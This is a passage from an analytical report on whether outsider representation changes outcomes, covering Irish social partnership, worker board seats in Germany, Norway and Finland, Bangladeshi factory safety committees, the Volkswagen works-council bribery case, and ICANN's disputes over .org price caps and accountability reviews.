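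The Pillar's weakness was clearest in 2003, when the National Women's Council and the Community Platform, an alliance of anti-poverty groups, rejected the next national agreement. The government dropped them from the partnership bodies and brought in other organisations. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rivals to be able to take a representative's seat so that she would stay loyal to the people she spoke for. In Ireland the government chose the replacements, so representatives had a reason to please the government instead.

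The system broke down in late 2009, during the financial crisis, when talks with the public-sector unions failed and the government imposed pay cuts in its budget. The budget also cut most working-age welfare payments by about 4%, so neither the unions' seats nor the Pillar's prevented losses once money was short.

### Agreements at other people's expense

In the 1980s, the economists Assar Lindbeck and Dennis Snower suggested why unions and employers might neglect the unemployed. In their insider–outsider theory, the insiders are people with jobs. Suppose an unemployed woman would do a job for €25,000 a year, and replacing the man who has it would cost the firm €5,000 in redundancy pay, recruitment and training. He can push his pay to almost €30,000 before the firm would save money in the first year by replacing him. He and the firm can agree on that wage, which leaves the woman unemployed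 and may also lead the firm to hire fewer people.

Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers argued in 1986 that union wage bargaining could make unemployment last. Workers who lose their jobs in a recession gradually lose their influence in the union. The remaining members then bargain for wages that protect their own jobs but are too high for firms to rehire the others.

Some evidence comes from Spain, where a 1984 reform made temporary contracts much easier to use. By the early 1990s, about a third of employees had one. Samuel Bentolila and Juan Dolado found that each one-percentage-point rise in the temporary share raised permanent workers' wage growth by about a third of a point. Firms usually dismissed temporary staff first, so permanent workers could demand higher pay with less risk of losing their jobs.

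American road haulage shows how customers can pay as well. Until 1980, federal regulation limited entry to the industry and let haulage companies set rates together. The companies' association and the Teamsters union both fought deregulation. Nancy Rose later found that union drivers had earned about 50% more than comparable non-union drivers before deregulation and less than 30% more afterwards. She estimated that the union had captured at least two thirds of the industry's excess gains, which came from the payments of shippers who had no share in the arrangement.

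The main reply, from the economist Mancur Olson, is that a union whose members make up a large share of the population has good reason to avoid deals that damage the wider economy. If a deal raises prices, members who are 1% of the population bear roughly 1% of the cost, while members who are half the population bear about half. Lars Calmfors and John Driffill added in 1988 that small unions in competitive markets are also restrained, because a firm that pays too much loses business. They expected the worst results in between, where unions bargain for a whole industry, and found some support for this in a comparison of 17 countries.

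Later studies have not reliably reproduced that pattern, but they also do not show that coordinated bargaining generally harms outsiders. In *Negotiating Our Way Up* (2019), the OECD associated coordinated systems with higher employment than fully decentralised ones, including for women, young people and workers with few skills. This is a correlation between countries that differ in many other ways. A more direct example comes from the Netherlands, where unions and employers agreed in 1996 to give temporary workers more security while making some dismissals of permanent staff easier. A law based on their agreement took effect in 1999, but flexible work still spread widely in later years.

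Olson's argument depends on who belongs to the union. A federation that covers most of a rich country's workforce has many members who fear unemployment, have children looking for work, or buy what other members produce. In a country where most people work informally, a federation could enrol every formal employee and still have little reason to consider the harm to everyone else.

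## Do worker seats on boards and safety committees change outcomes?

Worker seats on company boards seem to have little effect on pay. In small German companies, giving workers a third of the seats did not measurably raise wages, and studies of Norway and Finland found no effect or a small one. Worker–manager safety committees made Bangladeshi garment factories somewhat safer, though mainly where managers already met regularly with workers.

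Company boards offer the best causal evidence on outsider seats of any kind, because laws often impose or remove workers' board seats on an exact date or at an exact company size. Companies founded a few weeks before such a date are probably much like those founded a few weeks after it. Later differences between the two groups are therefore more likely to come from the seats than in other settings, where the places that grant seats usually differ from those that do not.

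### A German law with a cut-off date

German stock corporations have an executive board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints the executives, sets their pay and approves major decisions such as large investments. From 1952, nearly every stock corporation, however small, had to let its workers elect at least a third of the supervisory board.

In 1994 the government wanted to end the requirement for worker directors at all stock corporations with up to 500 employees, and the opposition wanted to keep it for all of them. Under a last-minute compromise, existing corporations had to keep their worker directors, while those incorporated on or after 10 August 1994 did not need any unless they grew past 500 employees. An older corporation could not avoid the requirement by re-incorporating.

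*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared stock corporations formed in the two years before the cut-off with those formed in the two years after, 229 in all, using social security records of their employees' pay up to 2014. It made the same comparison among 12,639 limited liability companies, whose rules did not change, to check whether older companies paid differently from younger ones anyway.

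The researchers found no sign that owners had waited for the new law before incorporating, which would have made the comparison misleading. The two groups also went out of business at similar rates. The law changed who sat on boards. Among listed companies with up to 500 employees, workers held 29% of the seats in those incorporated by the end of 1994 and about 3% in those incorporated later.

The table gives estimates from comparisons within the same industry. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

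| Outcome | Difference in companies with worker seats | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay | 1% lower | 9% lower to 7% higher |
| Pay, adjusted for who works there | 0.4% higher | 3% lower to 4% higher |
| Labour share (wages as a share of value added) | 3 percentage points lower | 10 points lower to 3 points higher |
| Value added per worker | 2% higher | 18% lower to 28% higher |
| Fixed assets per worker | 80% higher | 5% to about 200% higher |

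The adjusted pay figure is the most informative because it removes lasting differences between the people each company employs. It is consistent with a small raise but not a large one. For comparison, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) puts the usual estimate of the American union wage premium at 10 to 20%. A narrower test for a jump in pay exactly at the cut-off date was too imprecise to add much.

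Worker directors also do not seem to have noticeably increased rent sharing, the extent to which workers earn more when their company does better. In companies without worker directors, a 10% increase in value added per worker went with about 0.7% higher pay. In companies with them, the figure was about 0.1 percentage points higher, a difference well within the margin of error.

Jäger and colleagues found no fall in investment in fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, which contradicts a well-known prediction. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued that workers with control rights would start "eating up" the firm. Owners have less reason to buy a new machine if they expect workers to take much of the return, which economists call the hold-up problem.

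The 80% figure is hard to take literally. It comes from about 200 companies and has a very wide margin of error, and other versions of the comparison gave smaller estimates, some not clearly different from zero. In their 2026 summary, Jäger and Schoefer say only that capital intensity was, if anything, slightly higher. More capital also doesn't necessarily benefit everyone. Worker directors may take a longer view than shareholders, or they may help managers expand the company for its own sake with money that would otherwise go to dividends. The study found no effect on profits but had no data on dividends.

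### What Norway and Finland add

Simply comparing wages at firms with and without worker directors can mislead. In *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020) used Norwegian records covering about 1.5 million workers from 2004 to 2014. Workers in firms with worker directors earned about 16% more an hour than workers in other firms, but the gap was about 2% after adjustment for worker and firm characteristics.

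Workers who moved to a firm with worker directors gained about 4% in wages compared with former colleagues who moved to a firm without them, and those who moved the other way lost about 3%. Firms with worker directors also protected their staff better when value added fell. A 10% fall reduced wages by 0.2% at these firms and by 0.9% at firms without worker directors.

Worker directors do not seem to be the reason workers do better in Norwegian firms that have them. Norwegian workers gain the right to demand a board member when their firm reaches 30 employees. The share of firms with a worker director jumps at that size, but wages do not. Pay also did not change significantly in the years after a firm got its first worker director. The apparent benefits disappeared once Blandhol and colleagues accounted for firm size and unionisation, so they conclude that workers in these firms do better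 because the firms are larger and more unionised.

The Norwegian result is useful because Norwegian companies have a single board, which is closer to daily business than a German supervisory board. But the test at the 30-employee threshold covers firms where workers can demand only one seat, so it can't show how giving workers a larger share of the board would affect a big company.

Worker seats appear to have had more effect in Finland. A 1991 law gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. Firms and workers negotiated the form of representation, which usually involved sharing information rather than shifting formal power. In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) compared firms above and below the threshold before and after the reform and found that representation raised output per worker. Wages rose slightly, according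 to Jäger and Schoefer.

Finnish workers were no less likely to quit after the reform, so the seats probably did not make their jobs much more attractive. But firms laid off fewer people during the recession of the early 1990s, a benefit that wage data alone would not show. A 2008 reform that introduced shop-floor representation had more limited effects, according to *Voice at Work*.

With another colleague, Jäger and Schoefer also examined ten major reforms of this kind across 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019. They found no significant effect on wage growth, the labour share or economic growth. The margins of error are wide, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

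### Why did the seats change so little?

Worker directors may have limited effect partly because they are nearly always in a minority, so the other members can outvote them by voting together. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must give workers half the seats, but the chair, who generally represents the shareholders, can break a tie, so the shareholder side still wins every vote if it is united. Consistent with this, a 2004 study by Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid, which Blandhol and colleagues discuss, found that raising workers' share of seats from a third to a half had no significant effect on average wages.

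Worker seats might have a larger effect when they carry more power. Jäger and colleagues cite a 1981 estimate by Jan Svejnar that equal representation raised wages by 6% in German iron, steel and mining after a 1951 law. But Svejnar compared whole industries, so other differences between them could have contributed.

Voting power can't be the only reason, because German supervisory boards seem to decide most things unanimously and do not set wages. Unions and employers' associations negotiate minimum pay for whole sectors. Many workplaces also have a works council, an elected employee body with a say over matters such as working hours and dismissal procedures. If these institutions already protect workers, a board seat adds little.

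The evidence for this explanation is mixed. If it were right, board seats should have a larger effect where collective agreements cover fewer workers, but Jäger and colleagues found no larger effect on pay in such industries. Coverage still averaged about 42% there, so this was a weak test. A recent study of large French firms, which had to seat workers from 2015, found similar results to the German and Finnish studies, although French labour relations are much more hostile. This makes it less likely that seats have little effect only where labour relations are already good. But collective agreements cover nearly all workers in France, so the study can't tell us what effect seats would have without them. Results could differ in the United States, where about 6% of private-sector workers have such an agreement.

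Another possibility is that seats work through information and trust. A worker director can tell executives about a problem on the factory floor and tell colleagues whether the company is really short of money. That might help both sides avoid waste or unnecessary layoffs, as in Finland. It would do less for pay, because an owner who understands that workers want more money may still be unwilling to give it to them. On this view, seats should help most with problems that both sides want to solve but only one side can see, and factory safety is partly a problem of this kind.

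### A trial in Bangladeshi garment factories

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing 1,134 garment workers. The government then required every factory with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee, with equal numbers of workers and managers and a president chosen by management. Each committee must meet and assess the factory's risks at least once a quarter and recommend improvements to the employer. Factory owners saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining and resisted them. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules and then did little to enforce them.

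Foreign buyers had more leverage. European brands signed the Bangladesh Accord with trade unions, while 29 mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, formed the separate Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The Alliance could bar a factory from supplying any of its members, and it suspended 179 factories in about five and a half years.

For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), Boudreau persuaded the Alliance to introduce its safety committee programme in random order. The trial covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. In 41 of them, the Alliance trained four committee members for two days, required the committee to write an action plan, and checked for six months that it carried out the plan. Factories that repeatedly failed to send evidence moved closer to suspension. The other 43 factories had to wait for the programme until the study ended. The Alliance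 helped fund the research but had no right to review or block the paper.

The trial tested what happens when powerful customers insist that factories use existing worker seats, rather than what happens when workers first get seats. Almost all the factories formally had a committee at the outset, but one committee in ten had never met, and only 15% had ever carried out a risk assessment.

About five months after the first visit, 56% of committees in the programme had done a risk assessment, compared with 15% of the others. Committees in the programme also met about twice a quarter, while the others met just over once. The next table shows the effects on three broad indexes in standard deviations, a measure of how much factories typically differ from one another. Boudreau judged the quality of management by how often managers held meetings with workers about production.

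| Index | All factories | Worse-managed half | Better-managed half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | +0.22 | +0.08 | +0.36 |
| Safety | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.23 |
| Job satisfaction and mental well-being | −0.15 | −0.27 | −0.03 |

The gain in safety is small but credible, because trained assessors who visited the factory floor recorded much of it. They found, for example, more workers wearing protective equipment and more machines with proper guards. The committees had no measurable effect on building repairs, which are often expensive.

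Medical records are harder to interpret, because a good committee may encourage people to report injuries. In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, about 15% fewer workers visited the clinic each day, though this result is only suggestive. Officially recorded injuries rose slightly, mostly minor ones, probably because reporting improved. No worker died at any of the factories during the study, so the study can't show whether committees prevent disasters.

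The improvements did not appear to reduce wages or employment. Both fell by an estimated 1% or so, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. Output per worker did not fall measurably either.

The difference between well and badly managed factories is clear for compliance, but for safety it could be due to chance. To explain the surprising drop in job satisfaction, Boudreau guesses that in badly managed factories, the committee may have shown workers that their employer was unwilling to cooperate. Satisfaction in those factories later returned to about the level of the factories that were still waiting.

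A few months after the close monitoring ended, the factories in the programme still followed the law better than the waiting factories. Their lead on safety had fallen by almost half and was no longer statistically significant, partly because the waiting factories had improved too.

Information seems to explain more of the results than bargaining power does. Committees in the programme kept longer minutes with more discussion of specific actions. Workers reported more safety concerns, although the estimate is imprecise. They did not say that their committees had gained more authority over safety policy. Managers may have been responsible for much of the better flow of information, since worker representatives did not report speaking up more in meetings.

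Factories could also satisfy the buyers' supervision without doing the work it was meant to check. Of 36 factories that had taken part in the programme by the second visit, 13 had committees that had not done a risk assessment, although the Alliance's records showed that they had. Boudreau's team concluded that a couple of these factories had falsified the record.

### The Volkswagen works council

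At the start of the Bangladeshi trial, in 10% of factories, at least one worker representative said management had offered bribes or tried to block the committee's work. Such claims are usually hard to prove, but similar ones at Volkswagen, the German carmaker, led to criminal convictions.

Klaus Volkert chaired Volkswagen's works council from 1990 to 2005 and also sat on its supervisory board. Workers were unusually powerful on that board. They held half of its 20 seats, and a special law required two thirds of the board to approve building or moving a plant, so they could block either by voting together. The state of Lower Saxony, a large shareholder with its own seats, often shared their interest in keeping local jobs.

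Peter Hartz, Volkswagen's personnel director, had the company pay Volkert nearly €2 million in secret bonuses over about a decade. The company also paid for luxury trips and prostitutes for works council members, and gave Volkert's girlfriend several hundred thousand euros under a sham contract. Hartz confessed, and in 2007 a court in Braunschweig gave him a two-year suspended sentence and a fine of €576,000. The following year it sentenced Volkert to two years and nine months in prison.

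It is less clear what Volkswagen got for its money. German law forbids employers to favour works council members because of their office, so prosecutors did not have to show that Volkert had changed any particular decision. In 1993, before the bonuses began, he and Hartz had negotiated a compromise in which workers accepted a four-day week and lower annual pay to avoid up to 30,000 layoffs. The bonuses may have bought his cooperation in later years, or he may have cooperated because he still believed in that kind of deal.

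The sum was tiny for a company with hundreds of thousands of employees. So much of the workers' influence at Volkswagen ran through Volkert that Hartz could concentrate on him, so the extra guardians did not make capture expensive. The workers who elected Volkert could have voted him out, but they did not know about the payments, which came to light in 2005 after the company began looking into suspected front companies linked to a manager at its Škoda subsidiary.

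An employer can also fund a more agreeable rival to the existing worker representatives, which undermines the competition that Ayres and Braithwaite counted on to keep representatives honest. Siemens, the German engineering company, secretly gave about €30 million to the head of AUB, a small employees' association that ran candidates against the main metalworkers' union in works council elections. AUB's head went to prison in 2008.

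## Who prevails at ICANN when internet users object?

Internet users have mostly lost at ICANN when they objected without a powerful ally. Since 2019 they have failed to keep a limit on the price of .org names, and the committee that represents them has twice failed to restore ICANN's overdue accountability reviews. They did help stop the sale of the .org registry, but only after California's Attorney General told ICANN to refuse it.

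### What ICANN controls

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit company in California, manages the master list of internet address endings, such as .org, .com and .de, that computers use to find websites. For each general-purpose ending, it signs a contract with an operator called a registry. Registries sell names wholesale to registrars such as Namecheap, which sell them to the public. A registry whose ending is missing from the list has almost nothing to sell, so ICANN can attach conditions to its contracts. But ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) bar it from regulating what websites publish.

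The board has 16 voting directors. Three "supporting organisations", which develop policy, nominate six of them, and the users' side nominates one.

| Body | Whom it brings together | Directors it nominates |
|---|---|---|
| Address Supporting Organization | The regional bodies that hand out numerical internet addresses | 2 |
| Country Code Names Supporting Organization | Managers of national endings such as .de | 2 |
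| Generic Names Supporting Organization | Registries, registrars, other businesses and noncommercial groups | 2 |
| At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC) | Individual internet users | 1, through the wider At-Large community |
| Governmental Advisory Committee | Governments | None, but it sends a liaison without a vote |

A nominating committee picks eight more directors, and ICANN's president holds the last seat. ALAC appoints five of the nominating committee's 15 voting members, so users have more influence over the board than their single seat alone gives them. The board needs a 60% vote to reject advice from governments when none of them formally objects to it, but only an ordinary majority to reject advice from ALAC.

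### From 34,000 voters to 20

Users once had a much stronger claim to seats on the board. ICANN's founders intended them to elect nine of its 19 directors, and in October 2000 it held an online election for the first five, one for each region of the world. Anyone aged 16 or over with an email address and a postal address could take part. About 158,000 people registered, 76,000 completed the process and 34,000 voted. Europeans elected Andy Müller-Maguhn, a spokesman for a German hackers' club, and North Americans elected Karl Auerbach, an engineer and critic of ICANN.

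Auerbach soon found that his seat did not guarantee him access to ICANN's financial records. When he asked to see them, the management wanted him to accept its conditions first. He sued, and in 2002 a California court ordered ICANN to let him inspect the records.

By then the board was already abolishing the elections, for reasons that had some merit. Voters made up a tiny share of the world's internet users, only about 130 of them were in Africa, and companies or national campaigns could easily sign up supporters. A study committee led by the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt had proposed addressing these problems by limiting the vote to people who owned domain names. The board instead ended direct elections altogether, and the elected directors left in 2003.

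Users got the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC) instead, at first with only a non-voting liaison on the board. They regained one voting seat in 2010. ALAC's 15 members and the heads of five regional user organisations now choose who fills it. These 20 people are easier to organise than 34,000 strangers and probably know the candidates better, but hardly any of the users they represent could name one of them.

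### The Empowered Community

Until 2016 ICANN managed the master list under a contract with the US government, which could in principle have given the work to someone else. When that contract ended, ICANN's participants wanted another way to discipline the board, so they created the Empowered Community, an association of the five bodies in the table above. It can sue ICANN and formally appoints every director except the president.

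Each body has one vote. To reject a board action, one body must accept a petition within 21 days and win the support of another within the next seven. ICANN then holds a public forum, after which the bodies have another 21 days to support or oppose the petition, and any that don't respond are counted as abstaining. The thresholds come from Annex D of the bylaws, which btw.media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member* explains in detail.

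| Power | Bodies needed to reach the forum | Bodies needed to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a change to the fundamental bylaws or articles, or a sale of nearly all ICANN's assets | None | 3 in favour, at most 1 against |
| Reject a change to the ordinary bylaws | 2 | 3 in favour, at most 1 against |
| Reject a budget, a strategic or operating plan, or certain decisions about running the master list | 2 | 4 in favour, at most 1 against |
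| Ask for reconsideration or start an independent review | 2 | 3 in favour, at most 1 against |
| Remove a director picked by the nominating committee | 2 | 3 in favour, at most 1 against |
| Remove a director whom one body nominated | That body alone | Three quarters of that body |
| Recall the whole board except the president | 3 | 4 in favour, at most 1 against |

If a dispute concerns a policy that one supporting organisation developed, that organisation may have to be among the supporters. Governments have no say if the board was carrying out their advice, and a threshold of four supporters then falls to three.

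ALAC cannot block a decision by itself. With one ally it can stop a fundamental change, because two objections are enough, but it can only open a discussion about an ordinary change, which takes effect unless a third body joins them. Abstentions make rejection harder still. When governments take no position, all four of the other bodies must agree to reject a budget.

The generic names organisation's support is particularly hard to win. Its council has two houses and can support a petition only with a majority in each. Registries and registrars hold six of the seven votes in one house, so if they vote together, they can keep the organisation out of a dispute about their own contracts, even if every business user and charity in the other house disagrees.

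### Price caps on .org

The .org registry belongs to a nonprofit, the Public Interest Registry. Its 2013 contract capped the wholesale price of a .org name at $8.25 that year and let the cap rise by 10% a year. In 2018 ICANN's staff began negotiating new contracts for .org and .info, mostly by telephone, and proposed dropping the price caps.

ICANN invited comments in the spring of 2019. According to btw.media, it received more than 3,200 submissions on .org and 514 on .info. Nearly all the .org submissions opposed the change. Many pointed out that a charity cannot easily give up an address it has printed on leaflets and used for email for years. ICANN's staff replied that competition from newer domain endings would restrain prices. The new contracts also still required six months' notice before renewal prices rose, and let customers renew at the old price for up to ten years before an increase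 took effect. The staff signed the contracts on 30 June without a formal board vote.

Campaigns can generate large numbers of similar letters, so a comment count does not reliably measure public opinion. ICANN had a duty to address the arguments, though not to follow the majority.

Namecheap, which manages over ten million domain names, asked the board to reconsider and, when the board refused, took the case to an independent panel of three arbitrators. ICANN argued that Namecheap had suffered no harm because prices had not yet jumped. In the *Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel* by Hendrix, Kim and Siefarth (2022), the arbitrators held that Namecheap had standing because of the risk of future increases and the damage to its right to a proper procedure. They found that ICANN had not decided openly or followed a proper process for judging the public interest, and that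 the board should have made the decision. They rejected the claim of discrimination and did not find that the bylaws required price caps.

The panel could declare a violation but only recommend a remedy. It suggested hiring an economist, and ICANN chose Gregory Leonard of Charles River Associates. ICANN's *Minutes* (2024) report his finding that, in the four years after the caps ended, the price of .org had not risen and that of .info had risen no faster than the cap would have allowed. He concluded that neither registry had lasting market power. Namecheap objected that the registries were probably waiting for the dispute to end before raising prices. This is a serious weakness in Leonard's evidence, because a company has good reason to keep its prices down while a panel is examining them. Leonard replied that he had also looked at competition and at the prices of other domain endings.

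On 10 November 2024 the board voted to leave both contracts uncapped, with 13 directors in favour and two abstaining. León Sánchez, the director from the At-Large seat, chaired the committee that recommended this and moved the resolution. According to btw.media, directors owe their duties to ICANN and not to the people who nominated them, so he broke no mandate, but users who expected the seat to give them an advocate did not have one in this vote.

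Namecheap had meanwhile gone to court in Los Angeles, and the court confirmed the panel's decision in February 2025. Namecheap then asked it to order ICANN to negotiate prices with the registries. The court refused in July because ICANN had considered the recommendations and there was "nothing for this Court to enforce", as Murphy (2025) reported in *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps*. Namecheap ended a second independent review in November 2025 but kept the right to file a third. ICANN's board could not restore the caps alone even if it wanted to, because the registries would have to agree to amend their contracts.

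Customers have so far lost less than they feared. Murphy (2026), in *Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps*, found that .org's wholesale price had not risen since 2019, while .info's had gone from $10.84 to $19, or just under 10% a year. The old formula, which started from $8.16 in 2013, would have allowed about $25.60 by 2025. Future prices will be a better test of the effect of removing the caps, because no case is now pending.

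### The sale that ICANN refused

In November 2019, less than five months after the caps ended, the Internet Society announced that it would sell the Public Interest Registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for about $1.1 billion. The registry would become a for-profit company with $360 million of debt. Under its contract with the registry, ICANN could refuse a change of owner on reasonable grounds.

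Protests against the sale began within days. Charities and digital rights groups campaigned, demonstrators delivered a petition to ICANN's Los Angeles offices, and the board held a public forum in March 2020. Ethos responded by offering to cap price increases until June 2027 and to create a Stewardship Council that could veto changes to the registry's policies on censorship and the use of customers' data.

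The board found the council inadequate, even though a council with a veto is a stronger outsider seat than most. The registry's directors would have had to approve the council's members, who might therefore become "captured by or beholden to" the owners, and ICANN would have had to enforce the arrangement. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) also cite the debt, the secrecy about the investors and Ethos's lack of experience.

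On 15 April 2020 California's Attorney General, Xavier Becerra, whose office supervises the state's nonprofits, wrote that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval" of the sale. He warned that he would take whatever action was necessary to protect the nonprofit community. The next day ICANN and the registry agreed to extend the deadline for a fifth time, and on 30 April ICANN's board refused the sale.

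The board maintained that Becerra's letter was one factor among many and did not decide the outcome by itself. Most of the board's objections do not depend on the letter. But earlier that month ICANN was still asking the registry detailed questions about its promises and had told it how to improve the Stewardship Council. This suggests that approval with conditions remained possible until Becerra wrote. He could take ICANN to court for departing from its charitable purpose, which the demonstrators could not easily do.

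The price-cap dispute supports the same conclusion. Thousands of objections to uncapped prices had failed to persuade ICANN the year before, when no public authority had backed them. The comparison is imperfect because the sale was a more drastic change and ICANN had an explicit right to refuse it.

The protest probably mattered most by delaying the decision and drawing in Attorney General Becerra. ICANN repeatedly extended the deadline while it asked for more information, and Becerra opened his inquiry in January, two months into the campaign. In his letter, he cited the wide opposition and the near absence of support from anyone outside the deal. The sale might well have closed before he looked at it if there had been no protest, but the protest alone would probably have led only to a sale with better promises attached.

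### The missing accountability reviews

ICANN's bylaws require a team of community members to review its accountability and transparency every five years. The third team reported in May 2020. The board postponed the fourth review in 2024, and in May 2025 postponed it again with no end date.

The board's reasons were that volunteers were overloaded with reviews, ICANN had not finished carrying out the third review team's recommendations, and the board wanted the community to reconsider the whole review system first. *ICANN's mighty overlord flexes on transparency* (Murphy, 2025) described the plan as a review of the reviews.

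On 19 June 2025 ALAC became the first body to petition the Empowered Community for a reconsideration request. It accused the board of breaking the bylaws and usurping the community's role. If the petition had succeeded, the board would only have had to review its own decision, but no other body supported it within the 21 days allowed.

The managers of country-code endings shared ALAC's concern about the delays but thought the system needed a pause before another review began. Within the generic names organisation, opinion was divided, as the emails in the thread with Payne (2025), *Petition for an EC Request Reconsideration on on the postponement of ATRT4*, show:

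- The noncommercial group opposed the petition. It wanted to amend the bylaws to allow a pause with a time limit, after which the old duties would return.
- The registrars understood ALAC's concerns but did not think a petition was warranted yet.
- The intellectual property group supported ALAC, arguing that ICANN "simply cannot ignore its bylaws for the sake of convenience".

One council member, Paul McGrady, said he felt blindsided because he thought the bodies' leaders had just agreed on a different plan. The substantive objection was that the fourth review team, which ALAC wanted to fix the review system, could instead have added another long list of recommendations to the backlog, since the bylaws let each team set its own scope. ALAC (2025) replied in August that a narrow review would take less time and money than the improvised process replacing it.

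In May 2026 the board approved a bylaws amendment that suspended the reviews for up to 24 months and allowed another 90 days before the next one had to start. ALAC's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) calculated that the fourth review team might not report until September 2029, nine years after the third. ALAC also complained that ICANN was giving priority to selling new domain endings, which would bring in money. In *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission* (2026), a letter asking the other bodies for support, ALAC's chair, Jonathan Zuck, suggested that staying in breach of the bylaws might be better than rewriting them this way.

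Again nobody joined the petition. The country-code organisation consulted its members and declined. The address organisation consulted its regional communities and received no views in support, according to the Number Resource Organization's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026). The process ended on 9 June without a forum. Governments did not support either petition, although Murphy had considered them ALAC's most natural ally.

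ALAC made its own task harder. It filed on the last permitted day, which left the other bodies only a week to consult their members. Its notice also claimed that those bodies had dismissed the first petition without explanation, but ALAC had thanked their representatives for discussing it.

The rules for ordinary bylaws helped the board because silence from the other bodies let the suspension stand. If the duty to hold reviews had been a fundamental bylaw, the board would have needed three bodies to approve its suspension. It might still have succeeded, since four of the five approved other fundamental changes that July, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026). But the board, rather than ALAC, would have had to persuade the other bodies.

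### Has industry captured ICANN?

People who think the domain name industry prevails can point to ICANN's funding and to where its former staff work. Almost all of ICANN's income comes from fees that registries and registrars pay. Former ICANN staff often work in the industry, and in the .org sale a former chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, advised Ethos. The price-cap contracts show how this closeness can matter, because ICANN and the registries settled the terms between themselves and customers could only comment on a draft.

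But ICANN earns nothing extra when a registry charges more, because its main registry fee is a fixed amount per name, so a wish to enrich itself doesn't explain the price increases. The industry is also divided. Namecheap, a large registrar, fought the registries' freedom to raise prices, and an association of domain-name investors sent the first letter of concern about the .org sale. In the dispute over reviews, ALAC lost partly because a civil society group disagreed with it, and the amendment the board adopted is closer to that group's proposal than to anything the registries had asked for.

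Research on ICANN's legitimacy doesn't settle who prevails when users object. Hortense Jongen and Jan Aart Scholte surveyed 467 participants in 2018 and 2019. In a 2021 article, they reported that confidence in ICANN was fairly high on average, and higher among people closer to the centre, such as directors and staff. In a 2022 article, they found that many participants saw large inequalities of influence by region, language, gender and other characteristics, and considered them a problem. These perceptions were mostly not associated with lower confidence in ICANN.

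If people can think that influence at ICANN is badly distributed and still trust the organisation, their trust is poor evidence that outsiders have influence. The survey also covered people who already took part in ICANN, so it could not measure the views of outsiders such as a shop owner who pays for a domain name every year but has never heard of the organisation.

The three disputes fit a narrower claim than capture. Registries have strong control over their own contracts because they sign them and can help keep the generic names organisation out of a challenge. They have less control over the outcome when a powerful public authority intervenes, or when the other bodies disagree about how ICANN should govern itself.

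### Would governments do better?

The usual alternative to ICANN is an intergovernmental body such as the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency in which each state has one vote. A user in an authoritarian country would then depend on the government that censors her. At the agency's 2012 conference in Dubai, Russia, China and several Arab states proposed giving governments explicit rights over internet names and addresses, but withdrew the proposal after strong opposition. When the United States announced in 2014 that it would give up its oversight of ICANN, it ruled out any plan that put governments in charge.

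ICANN's distance from governments was useful in 2022. Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domain endings, including .ru. ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral and could not punish a country by cutting off its part of the internet. Revocation would have disrupted websites and email for millions of Russians, including opponents of the war. A body of governments might have refused too, but its members would have faced heavy pressure to vote with their allies.

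ALAC used the same comparison to defend the reviews. In its August 2025 letter, it warned that outside powers might be tempted to claim authority over ICANN if ICANN had no meaningful oversight of its own.

Yet governments have sometimes protected buyers better than ICANN. The US government still limits the wholesale price of .com names through a separate agreement with the .com registry, Verisign, which allows increases of up to 7% in each of four years out of every six. Like Becerra's intervention, this protection comes from American officials, and buyers outside the United States, such as a charity in Nairobi, have no vote on whether it continues.

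## Have multistakeholder standards held companies to account?

Standards that companies and campaign groups run together have rarely made companies do what they did not want to do. Membership is voluntary, and the usual penalty for breaking the rules is losing it. The best-known exception is a 2013 agreement on factory safety in Bangladesh, which unions could enforce through arbitration. Factories completed most of the repairs it required, but a rival programme that companies ran without unions reported similar progress.

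### How the model works

In the 1990s, campaigners linked well-known brands to sweatshops, deforestation and corruption. Governments in the producing countries often could not or would not enforce their own laws, and the brands' home governments rarely tried to regulate what happened abroad. Some campaign groups therefore worked with companies to write voluntary rules. By 2010, almost 40 international bodies were setting standards this way for products such as timber, palm oil, clothing and minerals.

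Typically, a board of company and civil society representatives adopts a code that, for instance, bans child labour. A private auditor then inspects the farm or factory. If the site passes, the company can put a label on its products or call itself a member in good standing. Workers and neighbours may be able to complain, and the standards body can demand changes or suspend the company.

Unlike a registry that depends on ICANN, a clothing brand can leave a labour initiative and go on selling clothes.

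### MSI Integrity's verdict

The broadest criticism of the model is MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), which draws on ten years of work and covers 40 initiatives. MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that began as a project of Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, first drew up more than 400 indicators of good design and tested them on ten initiatives. It also observed board meetings and interviewed 129 people in Cameroon and the Philippines who lived or worked where an initiative's rules applied. For the report, it mostly compared written procedures, sometimes for all 40 initiatives and sometimes for only the oldest or newest. It invited all 40 to check the data, and 21 responded.

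| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Who sits on the governing body? | Companies and civil society at 98% of initiatives, governments at 40%, affected people at 13% |
| Which group is largest? | Civil society at 42%, industry at 37% |
| Can people complain? | 27 of the 40 have a complaints procedure, and 3 require the injured people's views on the remedy |
| Do outsiders learn the result? | 7 of those 27 publish the outcomes of particular complaints |
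| Does the initiative measure its effect on people? | 5 of the 20 oldest had done so directly in the previous five years |

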